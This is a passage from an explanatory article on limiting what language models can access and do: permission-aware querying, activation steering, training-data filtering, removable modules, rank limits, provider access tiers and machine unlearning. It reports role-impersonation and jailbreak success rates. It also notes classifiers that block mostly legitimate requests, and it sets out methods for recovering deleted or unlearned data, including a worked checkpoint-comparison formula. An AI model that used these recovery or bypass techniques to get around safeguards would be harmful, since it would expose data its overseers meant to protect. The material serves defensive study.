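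The researchers scored refusals by F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were correct) with recall (the share of forbidden requests that the model refused) and has a maximum of 1. They tested a single model, a pair in which a second model checked the first one's query against the rules, and models fine-tuned on Spider with the correct decisions. The ranges cover the models tested, and the first two rows are for prompts without worked examples.

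| System | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.60–0.83 | 0.55–0.76 |
| One model writes, another checks | 0.87–0.88 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Model fine-tuned on Spider | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65–0.66 |

The best fine-tuned model, a version of Mistral-7B, had a recall of 0.929 on Spider, so it let through about 7% of the requests it should have refused. Its score fell sharply on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer rules. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway.

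Longer policies made every system less reliable. Klisura and colleagues report that the rate of wrongly permitted requests rose from 5.5% with short policies to 33% with long ones for the two-model system, and from 8% to 40% for the fine-tuned Mistral. These rates are hard to reconcile with the two-model system's recall of 0.974 on long policies. If recall was calculated as the paper defines it, the system permitted at most 2.6% of forbidden requests. The F1 scores also fell as policies grew longer, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

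Workplace requests outside databases were harder still. On OrgAccess, a test in which the right answer may be full, partial or no access, the two-model system had an average F1 of 0.38 on easy requests and 0.25 on hard ones. All the models in the study are small by current standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But an office can avoid these errors in database queries by letting the model write the query and having the database run it under the user's own account, so that the database refuses access to forbidden tables every time. The model should also see only the parts of the database's layout that the user may know about, since the name of a restricted table can be sensitive.

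### Steering the model's internal activity

Two other methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes AAAC, which requires no training. For each department, the researchers average the activations from a set of sample questions to get an "anchor". When a user asks something, AAAC measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, it refuses. In between, AAAC changes the activations *h* to

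*h* + *α*(*c*ₚ − *h*) − *β* Σ(*c*ⱼ − *h*)

Here *c*ₚ is the anchor for the user's own department, each *c*ⱼ is the anchor for a department whose material the user is not allowed to see, and *α* and *β* set the strength of the pull and the push.

The researchers tested AAAC on 11,000 questions whose correct answers differed across five departments. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded about 90% of the time against models with no access rules, and 28% to 31% of the time when the prompt contained the rules. AAAC reduced this to 8% to 10%.

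AAAC's results on ordinary questions are less informative. Its violation rate, measured by counting restricted terms in the answers, was 0.5% to 0.9%. The same models scored only 2.5% to 4.7% with no access rules, so the measure probably misses most of what an unrestricted model discloses.

*Permit* trains its changes to the activations. The researchers found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its activations mainly in a few directions. In one model with 3,584 numbers in each activation, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these shifts, though 95% required 162. Permit therefore calculates a short summary of the activations, *z* = *Rh*, where *R* is a learned table. It changes the summary to *z*′ = *Wz* + *b*, using values of *W* and *b* learned for the user's permission level, and converts the result back:

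*h*′ = *h* + *α* *R*ᵀ(*z*′ − *z*)

The test used medical-system records with four roles, each with four permission levels. The model received a record that included fields the user wasn't allowed to know. "Leakage" is the share of answers that disclosed restricted information, and F1 here measures how accurately the model gave the permitted facts. ControlNet is an earlier method that also changes activations.

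| Method | Leakage, Llama-3.1-8B | F1 | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

Permit did far better than written rules while keeping most of the useful answers. However, its leakage on Llama rose from zero to 1% when users tried to talk the model out of its restrictions, and the researchers claim no formal guarantee. They recommend using it to strengthen existing access controls, not to replace them.

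In a record with labelled fields, a program could delete the restricted ones before the model reads it. Learned permission is easier to justify for free text, such as a letter that mentions a client's address and illness in the same sentence, because such text is hard to split into permitted and forbidden parts. Even then, the office should use retrieval to keep out whole documents the user may not read, and rely on the model only to withhold restricted details in the documents that remain.

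### What the model loses when training is separate

Some patterns appear only when a model learns from two domains together. Suppose the software firm keeps clients' bookkeeping records in one domain and their payroll records in another, and both domains record who filed a late tax return. Half the clients changed bookkeeper last year and, independently, half changed payroll system. Clients filed late if they made exactly one of these changes, and on time otherwise.

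An adapter trained on the bookkeeping records would learn that 50% of clients filed late, whether or not they had changed bookkeeper. The payroll adapter would learn the same rate, whether or not clients had changed payroll system. Both adapters would therefore give every client a 50% chance of filing late, and no method of merging these predictions could recover the pattern. A model trained on both sets of records, matched by client, could predict every case. Real patterns are rarely this hard to detect from separate records, but any relationship between domains is harder to learn when no part of the model is trained on both.

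Retrieval only partly makes up for this. If a user may read both domains, retrieval can put one client's two records side by side, but it can't supply the thousands of other clients' records the model would need to learn the pattern. For users who may read only one domain, the access rules may be meant to keep that pattern from them.

Union adapters can learn these patterns, but each combination of domains needs its own adapter, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With *n* domains there are 2^*n* − 1 combinations, excluding no access at all, so ten domains allow 1,023 adapters. Each domain belongs to 2⁹ = 512 of them, so training them all means processing domain datasets 10 × 512 = 5,120 times, compared with ten times if each domain has one adapter. The total is smaller if nobody has access to many domains.

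| Most domains any user has | Possible adapters | Domain datasets to process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 55 | 100 |
| 3 | 175 | 460 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,120 |

Storage is a lesser problem. Fleshman and colleagues' adapters each had less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model, so 1,023 of them would take up about as much space as one more copy of it. Updates are a bigger problem because correcting one payroll document could mean retraining 512 adapters. The AAAC paper similarly criticizes systems with separate adapters, including Permissioned LLMs and AC-LoRA (2025), as expensive to train and hard to scale when permissions change.

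Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations than the maximum. They need only one adapter for each set of permissions that somebody has, so a company with 200 employees and ten domains needs at most 200. Many employees will share a role and therefore an adapter. The company could train union adapters for its most common roles and use retrieval for everyone else, including the colleague who covers for the payroll clerk for a day.

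## Limiting what a general model can do

The payroll clerk's permissions apply to documents, but an office may also want to withhold some of a model's abilities. The accountancy office's drafting program was fine-tuned from a general base model, which may also be able to find flaws in software or explain how to grow a virus. The receptionist answering a client's letter needs neither ability.

An ability can count as a privilege. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call a collection of abilities a capability profile and argue that each deployment should get the profile its users need. Most services give everyone the full profile. Rauba and colleagues point out that a provider typically runs one model capable enough for the hardest legitimate request, although most requests need much less. If a filter on the model's answers fails, the user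 can use everything the model can do.

Strict least privilege would start from a list of permitted requests and refuse the rest, but people use general models for requests that nobody listed. Developers instead list what to withhold, such as virology or cyberattacks. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, because any dangerous subject missing from the list stays available. A developer can enforce the list during training, inside the model while it computes an answer, or at the service that receives requests.

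### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They filtered out text about dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. A language model extracted keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of those in the main training stage. For the final stage, a weaker filter used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and removed about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

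The filtered models did no better than chance on dual-use biology questions without answer choices. Their scores on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology showed no clear decline. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred.

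That attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could run a much longer one. The unfiltered model was also below expert level, since the researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on a multiple-choice biology test in which always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that allowed such shortcuts before comparing the models, but the results still may not hold for a much stronger model.

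Filtering also withholds knowledge of the subject from all users, including vaccine researchers, and can remove much harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of 44%, meaning that 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract along with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They note that a model with a search tool may add little danger, since the user could run the same search.

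They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private. A company could filter a subject out of the model, put documents about it in a separate library, and let the model search that library only for trusted users. The model's ability in that subject would then depend on access to the documents, which a retrieval system can check on every request.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

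A developer can also train on the dangerous text but control which weights learn from it. Training changes each weight according to its gradient. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes multiplying these gradients by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, chosen according to the training text. If the mask is zero everywhere except in a reserved set of weights, only those weights learn from that text, and the developer can later delete them.

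Shilov and colleagues refined this method and tested it by removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Their training procedure treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- For some text labelled as other subjects, the procedure switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model in the normal way.

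Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. The method therefore tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering, which lets every missed document train the whole model. It was also harder to undo than a leading technique for removing knowledge after training. Restoring the model's performance on biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as with strict filtering, compared with 13 million for the post-training technique.

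Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects by adding a small module for each one to every layer of the model. Their main test used general text and four specialised collections, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The provider can switch on any combination of modules, so four modules give 2⁴ = 16 profiles from one training run, and using several at once didn't worsen performance. Producing five profiles this way took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models.

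| Method | Weights in the model | Subject removed | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | No clear loss outside biology |
| Reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 6% slower training on general knowledge |
| Modules, Roland and colleagues | 26 million | Topics of children's stories | Equivalent to losing about 6% of training |
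| Modules, Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Four specialised subjects | Nearly as good as a model trained on everything |

The modules have been tested in models with up to 5 billion weights, which is still small. Roland and colleagues also allowed an attacker only about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, and they expect more tokens would restore some of the missing ability. The developer must choose and label the subjects before training starts, and so can't later remove a danger that nobody anticipated.

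### Working out what was left out

Removing every document on a subject from the training data doesn't remove everything that helps a model with that subject. In Roland and colleagues' experiment on children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines could still predict them as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. It had learned most of what it needed from stories on other topics.

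A model may also infer a specific fact that no document states. Suppose none of the office's letters names the town a client is moving to, but one mentions a ferry, another a 20-minute drive to an airport, and a third the local tax rate. Each clue fits many towns, but all three may fit only one.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference by fine-tuning models on five tasks in which the training data only implied a piece of information. The models could state that information and use it in other tasks without writing out any reasoning steps. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. In some cases, fine-tuning worked when putting the same examples in the model's input did not, so a person who checks the documents a few at a time might not see what they reveal together.

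*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites other researchers' finding that models trained to make risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risky.

These experiments show that models can infer missing information, but the experimenters planted the clues. No model in them reconstructed a dangerous laboratory method from harmless biology. The filtering results are somewhat reassuring, since O'Brien and colleagues' models stayed at chance on some questions despite the data that remained. Roland and colleagues also found that, as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the missing subjects. But GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests that more capable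 models may be better at filling such gaps, so a developer should test the finished model for the forbidden ability rather than rely on searching its training data.

### Restricting computation for each request

Rauba and colleagues restrict a finished model for one request at a time. They define privilege as the internal computation the model can reach during its forward pass, the series of calculations that turns an input into an output. Lowering the privilege setting, *g*, reduces the computations the model can reach. Any computation available at a low setting is also available at every higher one, and the highest setting restores the full model.

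Their design has three parts:

1. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its text, the user's role or the model's uncertainty.
2. An allocator uses those signals to choose a value of *g*.
3. An enforcer applies that value inside the model.

The allocator is designed to find the lowest average value of *g* at which the model still reaches a required score. Because the parts are separate, a company could change its rules about who gets which setting without retraining the model.

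The enforcer works on the model's tables of weights. It replaces a table *W* with the product of two tables, *B* and *A*, and uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

*W*(*g*) = Σ *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, for *i* = 1 to *g*

Here *B*ᵢ is a column and *A*ᵢ is a row. The result has the same shape as *W*, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, is at most *g*.

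For example, a table with two rows and two columns might have *B*₁ = (1, 2), *A*₁ = (3, 1), *B*₂ = (1, −1) and *A*₂ = (1, −1). At rank 1 the enforcer uses only *B*₁ and *A*₁, and at rank 2 it uses both pairs.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First row of the table | 3, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Second row of the table | 6, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Output for the input (1, 2) | (5, 10) | (4, 11) |
| Output for the input (2, −1) | (5, 10) | (8, 7) |

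At rank 1, the second number in the output is always twice the first. The two inputs give the same output, so any later step that receives only this output can't distinguish them. No prompt can make this table produce (8, 7) at rank 1. However, a language model has many such tables, and another may preserve the difference between the inputs.

Simply cutting down the tables of an ordinary model damages it badly, because its training assumed full rank. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to work at many ranks. Each training step picks a lower rank *g* at random, measures the error *L* at that rank and at the maximum rank *m*, and reduces

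*e*^(−*s*(*m*)) × *L*(*m*) + *s*(*m*) + *e*^(−*s*(*g*)) × *L*(*g*) + *s*(*g*)

The algorithm also learns the values of *s*, which set how much each error counts. For a given error *L*, the expression is smallest when *s* = ln *L*, which gives that error a weight of 1/*L*. If the error is 2 at full rank and 4 at the lower rank, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the worse result doesn't dominate training. The separate *s* terms stop the algorithm from ignoring an error by making its *s* very large.

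### What lower rank cost in tests

Rauba and colleagues tested the method on three simple tasks: checking whether brackets balance, comparing the lengths of two strings, and checking whether one string contains another. The table shows the results for the last task with two models of about a billion weights. Each figure is an average over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| How the allocator chose the rank | Accuracy, Pythia-1B | Average rank | Accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B | Average rank |
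|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 100% | 2,048 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always the minimum | 76% | 128 | 97% | 128 |
| One fixed rank, chosen on separate data | 92% | 597 | 97% | 128 |
| Step by step while the model is uncertain | 89% | 291 | 97% | 128 |
| Straight to the maximum if uncertain | 90% | 859 | 98% | 135 |

For Pythia, going up step by step cut the average rank by 86% and accuracy by 11 percentage points. It also required running the model several times on difficult inputs.

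These allocators set the model's rank according to the difficulty of a request, regardless of what the user is authorised to do. If a stranger asks for a complicated software exploit and the model is uncertain, the allocator raises the model's rank. Allocating rank by difficulty may save computation, but it would be a poor security rule. An access control would also need a maximum rank for each user, which the design allows but these experiments didn't test.

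Rauba and colleagues came closer to access control when they suppressed school subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. Lowering the rank of a single part of the model usually had little effect, but in a few places it mainly lowered scores in one subject. They used a search program to combine such changes, and report that it lowered chemistry scores, or both chemistry and biology scores, without harming the other subjects they measured. The test was small, though, and low chemistry scores don't prove that a model can't give even one dangerous instruction.

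### Rank as a measure of dangerous ability

At a sixteenth of their full rank, Llama got 97% of the string questions right and Pythia got 76%, so the same reduction removed very different amounts of ability. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that rank is only a proxy and that a given rank may not correspond to any particular ability.

Rank also limits how complex a computation can be, which is different from how dangerous it is. Instructions for making a poisonous gas from two cleaning products are short and easy to repeat, as is a warning not to mix them. Reconciling a year of messy accounts is difficult but harmless. A low overall rank could prevent a model from doing the accounting while still letting it give the instructions, so a provider would have to find the parts that matter for each dangerous subject.

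A low rank can still remove an ability more thoroughly than a refusal does. In one test, Rauba and colleagues told Pythia to write a poem about the moon instead of answering questions about brackets. At ranks of 512 and above, a simple classifier could still read the correct answer from the model's last layer. At ranks of 64 and below, the classifier did little better than chance, but the model also could no longer answer when asked normally. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the ability back.

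They argue that repeated prompting can't recover a suppressed ability unless the allocator raises the rank, but elsewhere in the paper they warn that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning might recover it. Both statements can be partly right, as the example table shows. A prompt can't restore a missing column, but it may lead the model to the same answer through the computations that remain.

A user who has the complete weights can remove the protection by setting *g* to its maximum. The provider could instead release a version with the extra columns permanently removed, as it could release Roland and colleagues' model without its virology module. The user would then have to train the model to restore the ability. Reversible rank limits are therefore suitable only for a service whose weights stay private, and they depend on how well the provider protects its servers.

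### One model under different safeguards

The largest AI companies now mostly set limits in the service that provides a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, as one model with identical weights. Fable is open to general users and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Biologists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic planned a similar route for cybersecurity.

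In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed some risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This is closer to least privilege than refusing them, because a user who talks Opus 4.8 into complying still gets only what a weaker model can do. However, Fable 5 still handles any request disguised well enough to avoid the transfer.

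In February, OpenAI began giving defenders access based on identity and trust (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It later applied stricter limits to GPT-6 Astra, which it judged capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers can use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and defenders will get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general version can review code for security and fix flaws, but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

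OpenAI can also give some users less access than normal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts flagged as potentially high-risk.

In all these systems except the transfer to Opus 4.8, the restricted user still queries a model that has the ability. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The 8.5% it did not refuse would still have to get past separate classifiers and monitoring.

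### The case for identity tiers

A company testing its own website for flaws and a thief planning to break into it may send the same request. A service that has only the text to go on must refuse both or help both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes refusing such requests by default and letting users unlock categories of knowledge through verification. In its biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, while more sensitive material might require proof of identity or a biosafety certificate. A classifier checks which category each of the model's outputs belongs to.

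This restores a fail-safe default, at least within the categories on the list. It also lets the provider help legitimate specialists without giving everyone the same help. The check should happen outside the model, because anyone can claim to be authorised. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted authorisation claims it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

Access tiers are still coarse. A biologist who needs help with one vaccine experiment may get relaxed safeguards for every biology request. Providers can sometimes instead offer a narrower tool that lets customers benefit from a stronger model without giving them open-ended access to it. For example, all of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 but only scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review.

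### Objections to tiers

Verification favours organisations that the provider already knows or can easily check. tbreak reports that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. A hospital elsewhere faces the same attackers but would have to defend itself with the general version. OpenAI gave only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. A provider in that position has a commercial reason to favour large customers, even if it also has safety reasons for keeping the group small. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's staggered release also frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

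A gradual release is easier to defend if it is short and the criteria are public. Rauba and colleagues warn that capability limits could also be used for hidden censorship or discriminatory access. They recommend transparency and checks on how the limits affect different groups.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with access tiers, because the provider needs to know who is asking. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes identity checks and logging for all access to the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. Such a log would help investigate an attack, but it would also reveal the name of a lawyer who asked about a client's crime, or an employee who asked how to report an employer. A separate organisation could check a biologist's certificate and tell the provider only that it is valid. The provider would then hold less personal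 information, but would need that organisation's help to trace misuse.

A classifier will also block some legitimate requests by mistake, and even a good one can do this often. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The service then blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

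Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and expects its classifiers to block some harmless work, though less than Fable 5's did at launch. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. Verification helps the specialists who complete it, but not a student with an unusual question or someone whose account is wrongly flagged as high-risk. *Path to Astra* describes no way to appeal a high-risk flag.

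Verified users can misuse their access, as Linwei Ding did when he copied Google's files with a valid login, and a thief can steal a vetted researcher's account. A provider could limit the damage by combining identity checks with removable modules. A biologist's account would load the virology module but not the cybersecurity one, so a stolen login or a failed refusal would expose only the virology module. However, the provider would have to choose the modules before training, whereas it can change a rule about refusals within a day.

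## Revoking access and testing that limits hold

Within a day, a provider can change who may query a model, but removing a document from the model takes much longer. When the software firm revokes its training job's access to the clients' letters, the job can no longer read the folder, but the checkpoint keeps whatever the model learned from the letters.

Once a model has trained on a letter, nobody can simply subtract that letter's effect from the weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that each training update builds on all the earlier ones. If the model trains on the letter on the first day, every later update starts from weights that the letter has already changed. McGraw and colleagues add that the weights may fall under the same legal restrictions as the data.

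### When a person loses permission

When a user loses permission to read a document, the model often doesn't need to be retrained. Suppose the partner, the clerk and the accountant at the accountancy office use a model trained on the handbook, the reply templates and two tax guides. If the accountant may no longer read the second guide, the office removes the accountant from the model's list of users. The guide can stay in the weights because the partner and the clerk may still read it. The accountant can switch to a model trained only on the handbook and templates, and retrieve the first guide when necessary.

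If the guide has to be deleted because its publisher withdraws the office's licence, nobody may use it, and changing the list of users won't help unless the office removes everyone. In an intermediate case, the partner restricts the guide to herself. The clerk and the accountant then lose the model at once, and the office can later train a new one for them without the guide.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents: withdrawing permission to use a tool can stop a model from using it, but does not remove the model's ability to use it.

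### Withdrawing the model or training it again

When a document has to go, the office has five main options.

| Remedy | Result | Main cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Nobody can query it | Everyone loses the service | Backups and customers' copies |
| Retrain without the document | A model that never saw it | A full training run | The old model, and the same facts in other documents |
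| Remove an adapter | The base model as it was | Everything else the adapter learned | Copies of the adapter |
| Retrain one shard | A set of models that never saw it | Several models to run, often weaker ones | Old checkpoints for that shard |
| Approximate unlearning | A model that seems not to know it | Some damage to other abilities | Possibly the document's contents |

Withdrawing the model is the quickest way to stop leaks through the service, and the office can do this first while it decides what else to do. The NCSC advises treating a model as a representation of its training data and destroying or archiving it by the same process as the data. A company may have to keep something to explain past decisions, but the NCSC suggests considering whether the logs would be enough.

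Retraining from scratch gives the cleanest result, but it makes the old model more dangerous to leave lying around. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that someone who has both versions can compare them to recover the deleted text. Their attack scores each possible next token with

log *q* = log *p*(new) + *w* × (log *p*(old) − log *p*(new))

where *p* is the probability each model gives the token and *w* sets how much the difference counts. Suppose the old model completes "The bonus is" with "5%" at a probability of 0.3 and "4%" at 0.2, while the retrained model gives them 0.3 and 0.02. With *w* = 2, "5%" scores 0.3 and "4%" scores 0.02 × (0.2 / 0.02)² = 2. The old model alone would have suggested the wrong figure, but the comparison picks out the deleted one.

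Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage. On a collection of test documents, the small model Phi-1.5 reproduced the second half exactly 10.1% of the time before retraining and 0.4% afterwards. Using the versions from before and after retraining together raised the rate to 22.4%. For the larger Llama2-7B, the attack raised the rate less, from 38.4% to 43.8%. The attacker needs the weights of both versions, or their token probabilities, so the office should destroy old checkpoints and avoid showing users those probabilities.

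Removing an adapter is faster, but it works only if the office kept the document out of the base model and every other adapter. It also removes everything else the adapter learned, so the office will usually want to retrain the adapter on the remaining documents.

### Training on separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the cost of retraining, which they call SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It works as follows:

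1. Divide the data into equal shards, with each document in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without sharing updates between them.
3. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. To delete a document, remove it from its shard and retrain only that shard's model.

The result meets a strict standard, which requires that training on a document and then unlearning it give the same distribution of possible models as never training on it. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard because it limits a document's influence without reducing it to zero.

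Suppose the firm divides its 100,000 letters at random into 20 shards, and then has to delete ten randomly chosen letters. A given shard avoids one deletion with probability 19/20, and all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The deletions therefore touch about 20 × 0.4 = 8 shards, which hold 40% of the data. In general, with *N* documents, *S* shards and *K* deletions handled together, the expected number of documents to retrain on is

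*N*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*) − *K*

which here is about 40,100.

| Deletions | Shards touched, out of 20 | Share of data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

At 60 deletions, or three per shard, the firm retrains on nearly everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped helping at about that point. If the firm instead gave each of its 20 offices its own shard, and all ten deletions came from one office, it would retrain on only 5% of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping people who are likely to request deletion, but warn that this could make a model less fair.

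The slices in SISA save some more time. The firm adds each shard's data one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each addition, so it can restart from the last checkpoint it saved before it added the deleted letter. For a single deletion, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. The firm must also store the checkpoints and destroy any trained on the letter.

With 20 shards and 50 slices, unlearning eight records from a set of shopping data was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Unlearning 39 images was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the model's top five predictions, fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained base model made the loss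 much smaller. In a test with ten shards and 100 categories, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point, and the accuracy of the model's first prediction fell by about four.

The firm also starts from a base model, but SISA takes a lot of compute with language models for another reason. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that each shard needs its own model and every answer requires running all of them. Training one adapter per shard takes less compute, but the adapters use a lot of memory and may not generalise well.

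SISA's guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the models' outputs, according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). That assumption fails if a client reads a draft, recognises a phrase and asks the firm to delete the letter it came from. The paper restores the guarantee by selecting the shards independently of one another.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights without retraining it from scratch. One method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by increasing the model's error on the unwanted documents. Another, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on those documents towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other text the same. Both take far less compute than a full training run, but much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows the unwanted material coming back.

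Ordinary compression can restore knowledge that unlearning removed. Companies often save memory by storing each weight in 4 bits, which rounds it to one of 16 levels. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.51 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so compression cancels the change, as *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains. In *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), 4-bit compression restored knowledge after every gradient-based unlearning method tested, by 6 to 7 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. The methods that survived compression had lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, so there was little knowledge to restore.

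A method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) held up better under compression. On a set of books, compression didn't increase the model's recall of the unwanted text. On news articles, however, it raised the model's word-for-word recall score from 1.1 to 5.8 and its factual recall score from 19.4 to 28.8.

Further training can also restore unlearned material, even when the new training data doesn't contain it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. Questions about the same authors' birthplaces and jobs restored few of the forgotten names, but questions that asked for other authors' names in the same wording restored many more, sometimes after only a few updates. Rewording the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it reduced the effect. This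 matters to the firm because it fine-tunes on new letters that often follow the same templates as the deleted ones.

Deliberate attacks recover more of the unlearned knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few forgotten or closely related examples restored the knowledge fully, while unrelated examples did not. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and computer security questions after modest fine-tuning. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour.

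Some attacks that retrain a model to recover unlearned material exaggerate the risk to privacy. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that recovery is strongest when the attacker trains on the forgotten examples, but an attacker who already has those examples gains little by recovering them. The same training can also teach the examples to a model that never saw them, so *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends training such a model for comparison and checking whether the unlearned model recovers the material faster.

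Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal information it was meant to unlearn, and requires no access to the weights. Most tests check only the model's most likely answer, but deployed models usually choose at random among likely words. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that leaks rose sharply with the number of answers for almost all existing unlearning methods. In one example, three unlearned models left the new number of a Polish bus route out of their most likely answer, but gave it in at least one of 64 attempts. A model retrained without the source article also gave the number in at least one attempt, so at least some apparent leaks may be guesses.

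Some newer methods are more robust. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method leaked almost nothing in 128 answers on a test about invented authors. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing parts of the model's representations that earlier methods left mostly alone makes unlearning much more resistant to further training. But *BLADE* (2026) acknowledges that its new method is weakened by such training. The office could reasonably use approximate unlearning to make the model less likely to repeat the letter by accident while preparing a retrained one, but it shouldn't tell a client that the letter is gone.

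The office should also check who is asking for a deletion. Xu and colleagues warn that malicious requests can make a model forget too much or weaken its refusals.

### Checking the pipeline

The access matrix for the firm's pipeline had 20 grants and 76 refusals. An audit can start by comparing those grants with the storage system's logs. Suppose that over 90 days, the logs show no use of three grants:

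- The training job never read a checkpoint.
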